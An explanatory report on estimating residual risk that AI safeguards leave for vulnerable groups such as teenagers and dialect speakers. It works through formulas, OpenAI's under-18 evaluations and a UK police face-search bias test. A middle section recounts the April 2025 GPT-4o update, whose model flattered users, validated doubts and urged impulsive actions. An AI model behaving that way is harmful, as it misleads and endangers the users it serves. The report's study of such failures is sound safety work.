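# Assessing residual risk to particular user groups in deployed AI systems

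## What residual risk is and how it concentrates in one group

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards in place. Engineers use the idea, which predates artificial intelligence, for medical devices and industrial machines, and it applies with little change to a chatbot that gives advice, a speech recogniser, or a program that helps a bank decide who gets a loan. Developers train these systems to behave well, add filters and alerts, and restrict who may use them, but some harm still occurs.

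The harm that safeguards miss often falls unevenly. It may fall mostly on teenagers, people in mental distress, or speakers of a dialect that the system handles badly. Such groups can be a small share of users, so the average across all users can look excellent while the results for one group are poor.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines a *harm* as a negative impact on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, and *risk* as combining how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion. A hazard doesn't always lead to harm, because the user may dismiss the answer or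 a relative may step in.

International standards differ on how broadly to define "risk". ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two and gives priority to the safety standard. That seems the only workable choice when the question is who gets hurt, because under the general definition a company might measure a user's injury by what it costs the company.

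A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as model training, a filter, an alert to a parent, or an age limit. *Inherent risk* is the risk a system would pose without any safeguards. NIST takes its definition of *residual risk*, "risk remaining after risk treatment", from another standard, ISO Guide 73. This definition is broad because "treatment" can include passing the risk to someone else or accepting it. A chatbot company that buys insurance against lawsuits has treated its own risk, but the people its product harms are no safer. Ziosi and colleagues therefore exclude such measures.

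Residual risk never quite reaches zero. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous robots, compares the problem to building a playground. The builder can keep the climbing frames low, soften the ground and avoid sharp edges, but a child may still fall. One can extend the comparison, since the same soft ground protects a child with brittle bones much less than it protects the others.

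The NIST framework is changing. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0. These changes do not affect the definition of residual risk, which comes from the ISO guide.

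### Three routes to harm

Judging a safeguard requires an account of how the harm comes about. *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) gives one as part of a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy, restrict or stop an AI system. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions, as Srivastava acknowledges, and its only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. But its definitions are careful, and they are useful even without the rest of the method.

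Srivastava separates harm through failure, harm through intended behaviour and harm through misuse. In a failure, the system breaks a requirement that someone has set for it. A speech recogniser that mishears speakers of African American English is an example. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites earlier work by Mengesha and colleagues, who found that such errors left African American users feeling "othered", and that these users changed the way they spoke to make the machine understand them. For harm of this kind the expected loss is a product of three factors:

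expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H]

F is a failure in one unit of use, such as one conversation. H is the event that the failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. P(F) is the chance of a failure, P(H | F) is the chance that a failure leads to harm, and E[S | F, H] is the average severity when it does. Filters and human reviewers mostly lower P(H | F), while training the model to err less would lower P(F). Srivastava applies the formula only where severity has a natural scale, such as money or hours of outage. For psychological harm, one can still estimate the chance that it reaches a stated level.

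A system can also cause harm when it does exactly what its makers intended. Suppose a chatbot recommends paying off an expensive loan before building up savings. This is sound general advice, but a person with an irregular income and a chronic illness who follows it may have no money left for medicine the next month. Testing for errors would not reveal this harm, because the system made no error. P(F) therefore drops out of the calculation, and the assessor needs evidence about how correct behaviour affects people.

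Misuse means using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write to elderly people while posing as a grandchild. The risk depends on how often people try, how often they get past the safeguards, and how much damage each success does. Srivastava points out that the number of attempts changes in response to the system and its controls. The victims may not be users themselves, and NIST makes the same point about affected communities in general. A per-user rate therefore leaves out victims who are not users.

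For every route, Srivastava requires the assessor to record the remaining risk as either an upper bound or an explicit abstention, meaning a statement that the evidence does not support an estimate. The assessor may never treat a missing estimate as zero, and may count a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works. One reason is that a test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. After n independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. Twenty-nine clean trials therefore show only that the rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. In the refund case, the assessor abstains on harm from the refund policy itself because nobody has data on outcomes.

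### Three ways harm concentrates

Each factor in Srivastava's formula can differ between one group and other users. The group's members may encounter more errors, they may suffer more from the same error, or the safeguards may miss more of what happens to them.

Unequal error rates are the most familiar way that residual risk concentrates in one group. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3, all now long out of date, by placing short user biographies before test questions. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models did worse when the biography described someone with little schooling or a non-native English speaker, and the drop was largest when it described someone who was both. Most of the biographies were machine-written caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

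Later work with real people supports this. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that among Americans aged 35 to 54, the performance of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, was nearly 12 percentage points lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Among those 55 and older, the difference was 19 points. Differences in education, AI experience and task difficulty did not account for the dialect gap. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) offers a partial explanation for a related gap between fluent and less fluent writers of English. Across 34 models with downloadable weights, misspellings in a prompt did not carry over into the answer, but weak vocabulary and rhetoric did, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers.

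Some detectable gaps are too small to matter. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech models and found that six treated non-native English speakers significantly worse in the statistical sense, but the effect was negligible for most of the models. A group can also look equally well served on the standard safety measures and still receive more of an error that those measures do not count. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took posts by people in distress, added one sentence disclosing an identity, and collected replies from six models. On posts expressing suicidal thoughts, refusals, recognition of the risk and referrals to crisis services differed little on average between marginalised and majority identities. Yet several models more often attributed the distress to identity-related hardship when the added sentence named a marginalised identity, although nothing else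 in the post had changed.

Even if a system makes errors at the same rate for every group, some groups can face more risk, because the same answer can harm one person more than another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had three leading chatbots answer questions about health and money. Another model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for particular people whose profiles health and finance professionals had written. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. In a second experiment, adding facts to the prompts that users said they would disclose about themselves did not close the gap.

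The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the scoring model against human experts, and a model that has just read a list of someone's troubles may give an answer a lower score for that reason alone. But the direction is plausible, and it held for all three chatbots on both subjects. A score for a generic user applies to someone of ordinary resilience, so it is little help in judging the risk to the least resilient users.

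The clearest figures on safeguards that miss a group concern language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested automated filters in eleven languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs, profanity or open insults. Two of the filters were a smaller and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, a language model built to flag harmful text. The smaller version missed 15% of the statements in English and 72% in Hindi written in Latin letters. The larger version missed 9% in English and 77% in Hindi, so the gap between the two languages grew with capability. Measuring only false alarms would have hidden this gap. The smaller version wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless Hindi messages, compared with 40% or more in every other language, so it would have appeared to treat Hindi speakers best.

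Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems, and Qwen3Guard's makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, a different task from moderating hate speech. The absolute rates may not carry over to a live product. The difference between languages is harder to dismiss, since the same filter produced both figures.

### A million users

An invented example shows how such differences multiply. A chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, 2% of whom belong to a vulnerable group. Each week, 1% of the group and 0.1% of other users each face one hazardous event. The safeguards stop 70% of the events in the group and 98% of the rest.

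| | The group | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Events before safeguards | 200 | 980 | 1,180 |
| Share stopped | 70% | 98% | about 93% |
| Events that remain | 60 | about 20 | about 80 |
| Residual rate per user | 0.3% | 0.002% | 0.008% |

The developer can truthfully report that safeguards stop 93% of hazardous events and that fewer than one user in ten thousand encounters one that gets through. Within the group, one member in 333 encounters such an event. The group makes up 2% of users but bears three quarters of the residual risk.

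Before safeguards, the group's event rate is 10 times everyone else's. The safeguards let through 30% of the group's events and 2% of everyone else's, a further factor of 15, so the group's rate after safeguards is 150 times as high. If each event also did twice as much damage to a member of the group, the expected harm per person would be 300 times as great. The safeguards cut the group's events from 200 to 60, but they block a much larger proportion of everyone else's, so the group's share of the harm rises from 17% to 75%.

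An overall target does little to correct this. The developer could eliminate every remaining event outside the group and report that safeguards now stop 95% of events, without reducing the risk to the group.

Testing on a random sample has the same weakness. Among 2,995 randomly chosen users, about 60 would belong to the group. At the rates in the example, there is roughly an 80% chance that none of the 2,995 would experience an event that gets through, and the developer could then conclude that the overall rate is below 0.1%. But 60 group members with no such event support an upper bound of about 5% for the group, roughly sixteen times its true rate.

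### Who assesses, and when

The developer usually assesses the system first, testing it and its safeguards before release and monitoring them afterwards. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, has to reassess it for its own patients, pupils or applicants. NIST warns that developers often do not know how others will use a system, that deployers may not see how their use changes the risk, and that laboratory results may differ from real-world results. Regulators set requirements beforehand, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act does for the makers of high-risk systems, and can investigate later. Outside testers, such as academics and auditors, sometimes get access before release and can otherwise examine the finished product. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends that the people who build a model be separate from those who verify it. Srivastava defines four levels of separation,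 from a team that assesses its own work to an external party with no commercial stake in the result, and does not accept self-assessment alone where the possible harm is severe or irreversible. NIST also wants affected communities and advocacy groups to inform the work throughout. When the affected group is 2% of users, these communities and advocates may well notice a problem before anyone who looks only at average results.

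## Estimating what safeguards leave behind before release

Before release there are no records of harm from the finished product, so a developer has to estimate residual risk in steps. The assessor lists the hazards for each group, estimates each hazard's inherent risk, applies and tests the safeguards, and records the risk that remains for each hazard and overall.

### From a list of hazards to a record

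Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) offer a usable format for the list, a *risk register*, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They wrote it for AI agents, but it would suit a chatbot as well. Each entry names the part of the system where the trouble starts, how that part fails, and the harm that could follow. The organisation then attaches controls to each entry, and every control has to make the failure less likely or limit the damage. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after several controls.

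These entries leave out who gets hurt, so an assessor concerned with a particular group has to add that. One hazard may then need several lines, because dieting advice that is harmless to most adults can be dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This keeps the register short but disadvantages small groups, since researchers are less likely to have studied what happens to them. It seems better to keep a hazard that group members find plausible and mark the evidence as missing.

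Inherent risk depends on how often members of the group get into a dangerous situation and how often an unprotected system would then respond badly. Surveys, clinical statistics or data from an earlier product can show how often the situation arises. To learn how the system would respond, the developer has to test it with its safeguards switched off. This is only partly possible, because training is also a safeguard and the developer can't remove it from a finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two models used in ChatGPT, gives results for the model "without system-level safeguards", meaning without the protections added around it in the product. Those scores still include the effect of safety training, so they understate the inherent risk.

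The developer then chooses its safeguards (engineers generally prefer one that removes a hazard to one that only warns of it), tests them on cases from the group itself, and fills in the record. For an invented chatbot with 20,000 teenage users, the record might look like this:

| Hazard to teenagers | Weekly events with no safeguards | Share the safeguards cover | Weekly events left |
|---|---|---|---|
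| Advice that feeds an eating disorder | 100 | 68% | 32 |
| Reply that overlooks suicidal intent | 25 | 80% | 5 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | No estimate | No evidence | Unknown |
| Overall | At least 125 | | At least 37 |

The separate lines are more useful than the total of 37. The total is a minimum, because nobody has estimated the third hazard. It also mixes events of very different severity, so it could fall while the worst harm grew. One teenager may account for several of the events it counts.

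### A safeguard as a chain

The 68% in the table is the product of three test results. Suppose the developer tries to prevent harmful dieting advice by giving teenagers a stricter mode. The system has to recognise that the user is a teenager, which it does for 90% of them. A detector has to catch the dangerous message, and it catches 80%. Then the response has to be adequate, and 95% are. The safeguard works only if every link holds:

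coverage = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(A | R, D) = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684

The safeguard works only if the system recognises the user (R), detects the message (D) and responds adequately (A). It covers about 68% of cases and leaves 32% uncovered, although the least reliable step, detection, fails in only 20%. Perfect responses would raise coverage only to 72%, whereas perfect detection would raise it to about 86%.

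When a message fails to trigger the stricter mode as it should, the ordinary version of the chatbot may still answer well. The table therefore includes only messages that would get a bad answer without the stricter mode, but the assessor still has to estimate how many of those answers cause harm.

The multiplication is exact only if each figure describes cases where the earlier links worked. A developer may instead test the links separately, on different data, and multiply the results, which assumes that the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the three figures are compatible with any coverage from 65% to 80%. Coverage is 80% if recognition and response fail only in cases that the detector also misses, and 65% if no case fails at more than one link.

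Overlapping failures therefore improve a chain's coverage a little, but they can concentrate the remaining risk in one group. Suppose half of the dangerous messages come from teenagers who write plainly and half from teenagers who use slang and coded terms. The three links hold in 98%, 96% and 98% of cases for the plain writers, and in 82%, 64% and 92% for the others. The averages are still 90%, 80% and 95%. Overall coverage is about 70%, slightly better than before, but it is 92% for the plain writers and 48% for the others.

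Overlapping failures increase the remaining risk much more when safeguards back each other up, so that either one is enough to stop the harm. Two filters that each miss 20% of dangerous messages will together miss 4% if their failures are independent, and 20% if they miss the same messages. Filters with similar training will probably share blind spots. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the two sizes of Qwen3Guard missed 72% and 77% of the romanised Hindi statements, so using both would still have missed at least 49%.

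The figure for a single link can also vary widely with the test used. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three detectors of mental-health crises on two sets of messages that clinicians had labelled. OpenAI's moderation model had a recall of 42% on 1,800 simulated messages and 88% on 794 messages from an existing safety dataset. In the example chain, those figures would give coverage of 36% and 75%. Part of the difference arises because the simulated set included kinds of crisis outside the model's categories.

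The best detector in that comparison, with recall of 99% and 98%, belongs to Verily, a health technology company that employs most of the paper's authors. About 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger outright, and all were single messages in English. Detection is harder when a teenager hints at a problem over twenty messages, so the assessor shouldn't use 99% in the chain for such users.

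Testing the complete system on one set of cases avoids assuming independence and makes better use of the evidence. Suppose the developer tests each link on 200 cases and uses the lower 95% confidence limit for each. The limits are about 86%, 75% and 92%, and their product is about 59%. If the developer instead runs 200 cases through the whole chain and 137 have good outcomes, the lower limit is about 63%.

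### Age prediction

Safeguards for teenagers depend on identifying which users are teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT puts users into a teen mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if a prediction system estimates that they are under 18. The system uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the usual times of activity, and patterns of use over time, according to the company's January 2026 post *Our approach to age prediction*. An adult restricted by mistake can regain full access by verifying their age with a selfie.

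If the system misclassifies a teenager as an adult, the teenager loses the stricter protections, probably without knowing it. An adult misclassified as a teenager loses access to some material and has to submit a photograph to get it back. Suppose that 10% of a million users are teenagers, and that the system correctly classifies 90% of teenagers and 95% of adults. It would miss 10,000 teenagers and restrict 45,000 adults, so a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. A more sensitive setting might correctly classify 97% of teenagers but only 85% of adults. It would miss 3,000 teenagers and restrict 135,000 adults.

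OpenAI's announcement gives neither error rate. Even a published rate for all teenagers could mislead, because those who state their real age need no prediction. If 70% do so and the system catches 60% of the rest, it recognises 88% of teenagers overall but misses 40% of those who gave a false age or none. Some of them will have lied to reach material that teen mode restricts. This link may therefore fail more often in dangerous conversations than in others, and the 90% in the example chain would then be too high for the dangerous ones.

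The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, points to the same gap. Its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists among its open questions how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or used a false age. Parental alerts also require a parent to have connected an account to the teenager's. Nobody outside the company can estimate how many teenagers the alerts protect without knowing what share have a parent's account connected.

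### Harm from the safeguards themselves

Safeguards can add hazards to the register, most obviously by withholding useful help. Nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The company has an interest in that figure, and the categories are broad enough to cover almost any use. Still, a filter that blocked ordinary questions about biology or health would deprive many teenagers of help they use. Safeguards can also do the most harm to vulnerable members of the group they are meant to protect. A teenager with diabetes needs to talk about food and weight, which a filter might block, and an alert to parents could endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive.

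False alarms become a larger problem when the true cases are rare:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Nelson and colleagues applied this formula to an assumed prevalence of 2%. Verily's detector had a recall of 99% and a specificity of 99.2% on the simulated messages, which would give it a precision of 72%. On the other dataset its specificity fell to 86%, and the same formula gives a precision of about 12%, so roughly seven in eight alerts would concern someone who was not in crisis. They conclude that people should review the alerts, which costs money and exposes more private conversations to human readers.

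These errors can also affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models are old, but the people who labelled their training data had rated ordinary phrases in the dialect as toxic, and the same could happen with any filter that learns from human labels. A platform that used a filter with this bias to protect Black users from abuse would delete more of their harmless messages than other users'.

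A safeguard can also make people less careful. Parents who expect an alert may watch less closely. But testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts. Each of these side effects needs its own entry in the register that lists the people it affects.

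### OpenAI's under-18 evaluations

Until August 2026, OpenAI's system cards had no dedicated results for teenagers. OpenAI added them with the August update to GPT-5.6, in six categories. It took some of the most challenging examples from real use, including adversarial ones, and scored how well the models kept to its rules for under-18s. Language models do the grading in the company's content tests, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. These were the scores, where 1 is perfect:

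| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

In the card, OpenAI calls the results strong but adds that "no statistically significant differences were observed" between these models and the GPT-5.5 variants. That is hard to reconcile with the eating disorder score, which rose from 0.635 to 0.808. A rise that large would miss the usual threshold for significance only if the category had fewer than about 50 independent cases, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases.

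OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the next major model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, the two categories where Sol had scored lowest in August. OpenAI kept a section on under-18s in its October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

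OpenAI warns against using the scores to estimate how often failures occur, since the cases are deliberately hard. Sol's 0.808 therefore doesn't mean a 19% failure rate among teenagers who discuss food. OpenAI's wider content tests consist of cases that earlier models handled badly. On one such set, about signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, OpenAI scored its August 2025 model at 0.273. Ordinary conversations contain many easier cases, so the failure rate in them should be lower.

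Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate progress. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so if a developer collects an old model's failures and gives the same prompts to a new model of equal quality, the new one will get some of them right. The improvement on eating disorders may well be real, but a comparison on freshly drawn cases would be better evidence for it.

OpenAI also ran the Astra evaluations with under-18 protections in place, so they measure only what happens after the system has recognised a user as a teenager. A teenager whom ChatGPT takes for an adult does not get those protections. The hard cases in the tests raise the measured failure rate, while assuming that every teenager is recognised lowers it, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the failure rate among all teenagers. The score also measures whether answers follow OpenAI's policy,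 not whether teenagers come to harm. It is most useful for comparing versions of a model and finding their weaknesses.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

Someone still has to decide whether the results justify a release, and OpenAI decided badly in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

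The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

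The company relied on the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The metrics were a poor guide because the hazard itself could raise them. People tend to like agreement, and a user with a delusion may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it, so that user's approval is evidence of harm. Even if such users had disliked the model, they would have been too few to move the average. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to testers' judgement.

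A similar conflict arose with the August 2026 update. OpenAI also tests its models in long simulated conversations with adversarial users. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the share of violations tripled. This time the warning came from an offline test, and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its online trials, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

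That may have been the right decision, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But an online trial has to be very large to rule out a rise in a rare harm, and the card doesn't give the size of this one. Suppose the old and new models each handled 100,000 conversations, one in a thousand concerned self-harm, and the rate of bad responses in those conversations tripled from 1% to 3%. The developer would expect one bad response from the old model and three from the new one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance.

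## Finding the groups for which a system fails

An average score can hide the groups for which a system fails, so an assessor needs a separate score for each group. The assessor chooses the groups and the errors that matter to them, calculates how often each error occurs in each group, puts an interval around each rate, and compares the results. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the groups and errors and in setting the intervals.

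### Which groups and which errors

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed why test results should be split by combinations of traits. It tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from their face, using 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs were right for 88% to 94% of the faces. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would have shown a much smaller gap.

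According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that study prompted NIST to measure demographic differences in face recognition at the end of 2019. NIST searched 1.6 million US mugshots for one face at a time and found more false matches for African American women. HSToday noted that not every algorithm showed this difference, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

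Someone who compares the right groups can still miss a gap by measuring the wrong outcome. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm that ranked patients for extra care by their predicted treatment costs. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the patients' health instead. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked them lower. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

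The assessor therefore has to ask who each error harms. When police use face recognition to search for a suspect, a missed match may leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victim, while a false match can make a suspect of someone who was nowhere near the crime.

### A face search used by British police

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that most resemble it, as long as the resemblance is above a set threshold.

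The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested this software for the government, which published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches where the volunteer was in the database, so by this measure it was almost perfect for every group.

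The differences appeared in another 3,914 searches, for people not in the database. Any result above the threshold in these searches is a false match.

| Group | Volunteers | False matches, threshold 0.85 | False matches, threshold 0.80 | False matches, threshold 0.70 | True matches found, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
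| Black women | 60 | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |
| All | 401 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rates for Black men and white women were both close to zero, so neither race nor sex alone accounts for the 9.9% rate among Black women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 17% of the Black men it should have found, the highest miss rate of any group.

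The laboratory gives the 9.9% rate a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts the true rate somewhere between 5% and 15%. The roughly 590 searches used photographs of only 60 women, and photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error is what one would expect from about 130 independent searches. Treating every search as independent would have given a standard error about half as large.

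Ratios are even less stable. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that Black women got false matches almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings (9.9% versus 0.1%). But the rate for all white people was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, a pattern that arises when one person accounts for every false match. If that woman had matched nobody, the ratio would have been infinite, and a second woman like her would have halved it. The difference of almost ten percentage points is far more stable. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio drops to about five while the difference grows to 57 points, so a report that gives only one of the two can make the same software look better or worse as the threshold changes.

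The laboratory made twelve main comparisons and did not adjust for their number. Twelve independent comparisons between identical groups would produce at least one "significant" difference 46% of the time. A simple correction divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by twelve, giving about 0.004. The gaps between Black women and Black men and between white people and everyone else have p-values well below this threshold, but the overall gap between women and men has a p-value of 0.025 and is no longer significant.

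The laboratory's definition of an equitable system is more doubtful. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. Under the significance test, a smaller study makes a system look fairer. At 0.85, the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for Black men and for white people. The laboratory judged this variation too small to be significant. Reliably distinguishing 1.2% from 0.1% would take about 830 independent searches in each group, several times what the volunteers could supply.

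### What the police did with the results

Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads.

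Those two figures do not show how many true matches the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the true matches. Real pictures are often darker and blurrier, so the higher threshold may have discarded many true matches in practice, but false matches may also account for much of the 42-point drop. Forces could find out by checking, for each group, how many of their earlier leads proved correct.

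The Home Office and the council refused to tell the two reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the false matches occurred. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so a search is more likely to turn up a lookalike.

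A false match usually harms someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results by arrest figures to estimate who would appear at the top of the list. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those false matches.

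The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match and seek other evidence. It added that it had bought a new algorithm, police had reissued their guidance, and the police inspectorate would examine the practice. The human check is a real safeguard, but the laboratory did not test it, and the Home Office gives no figure for how often officers reject a false match. False matches are hard to spot because the software picks out the faces most likely to fool the officers. The rate at which officers reject them could also differ by group.

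By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, though video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

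The Home Office and police forces split responsibility as EU law splits it between provider and deployer. The Home Office supplied the system and commissioned the test so that police forces, as users, could check that they were meeting their legal duty on equality, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). Ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025, according to another answer in the same source. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In a statement from their association, the APCC, elected police and crime commissioners concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

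Group testing has since had some effect on practice. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live face-recognition cameras, a separate technology, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that the regulator, in its audits of five forces, called for accuracy checks and steps against bias. In November the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) announced government plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

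### How quickly the cases run out

The laboratory's tables give no separate rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, who were too few to say much about. Each added attribute makes the groups smaller. If an assessor records four attributes with 2, 5, 4 and 3 possible values, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations, or *cells*. A test of 20,000 cases then has about 167 in each cell if they are spread evenly.

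When n independent cases produce no failures, the *rule of three* approximates the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n. A cell with no observed failures is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 1.8%. To show a rate below 0.1% in every cell, the assessor would need about 360,000 cases in total.

Real cells also vary in size. If four unrelated traits occur in 50%, 5%, 10% and 20% of people, one person in 2,000 has all four. The test would contain ten such people, and if the system failed for none of them, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 26% by the exact formula.

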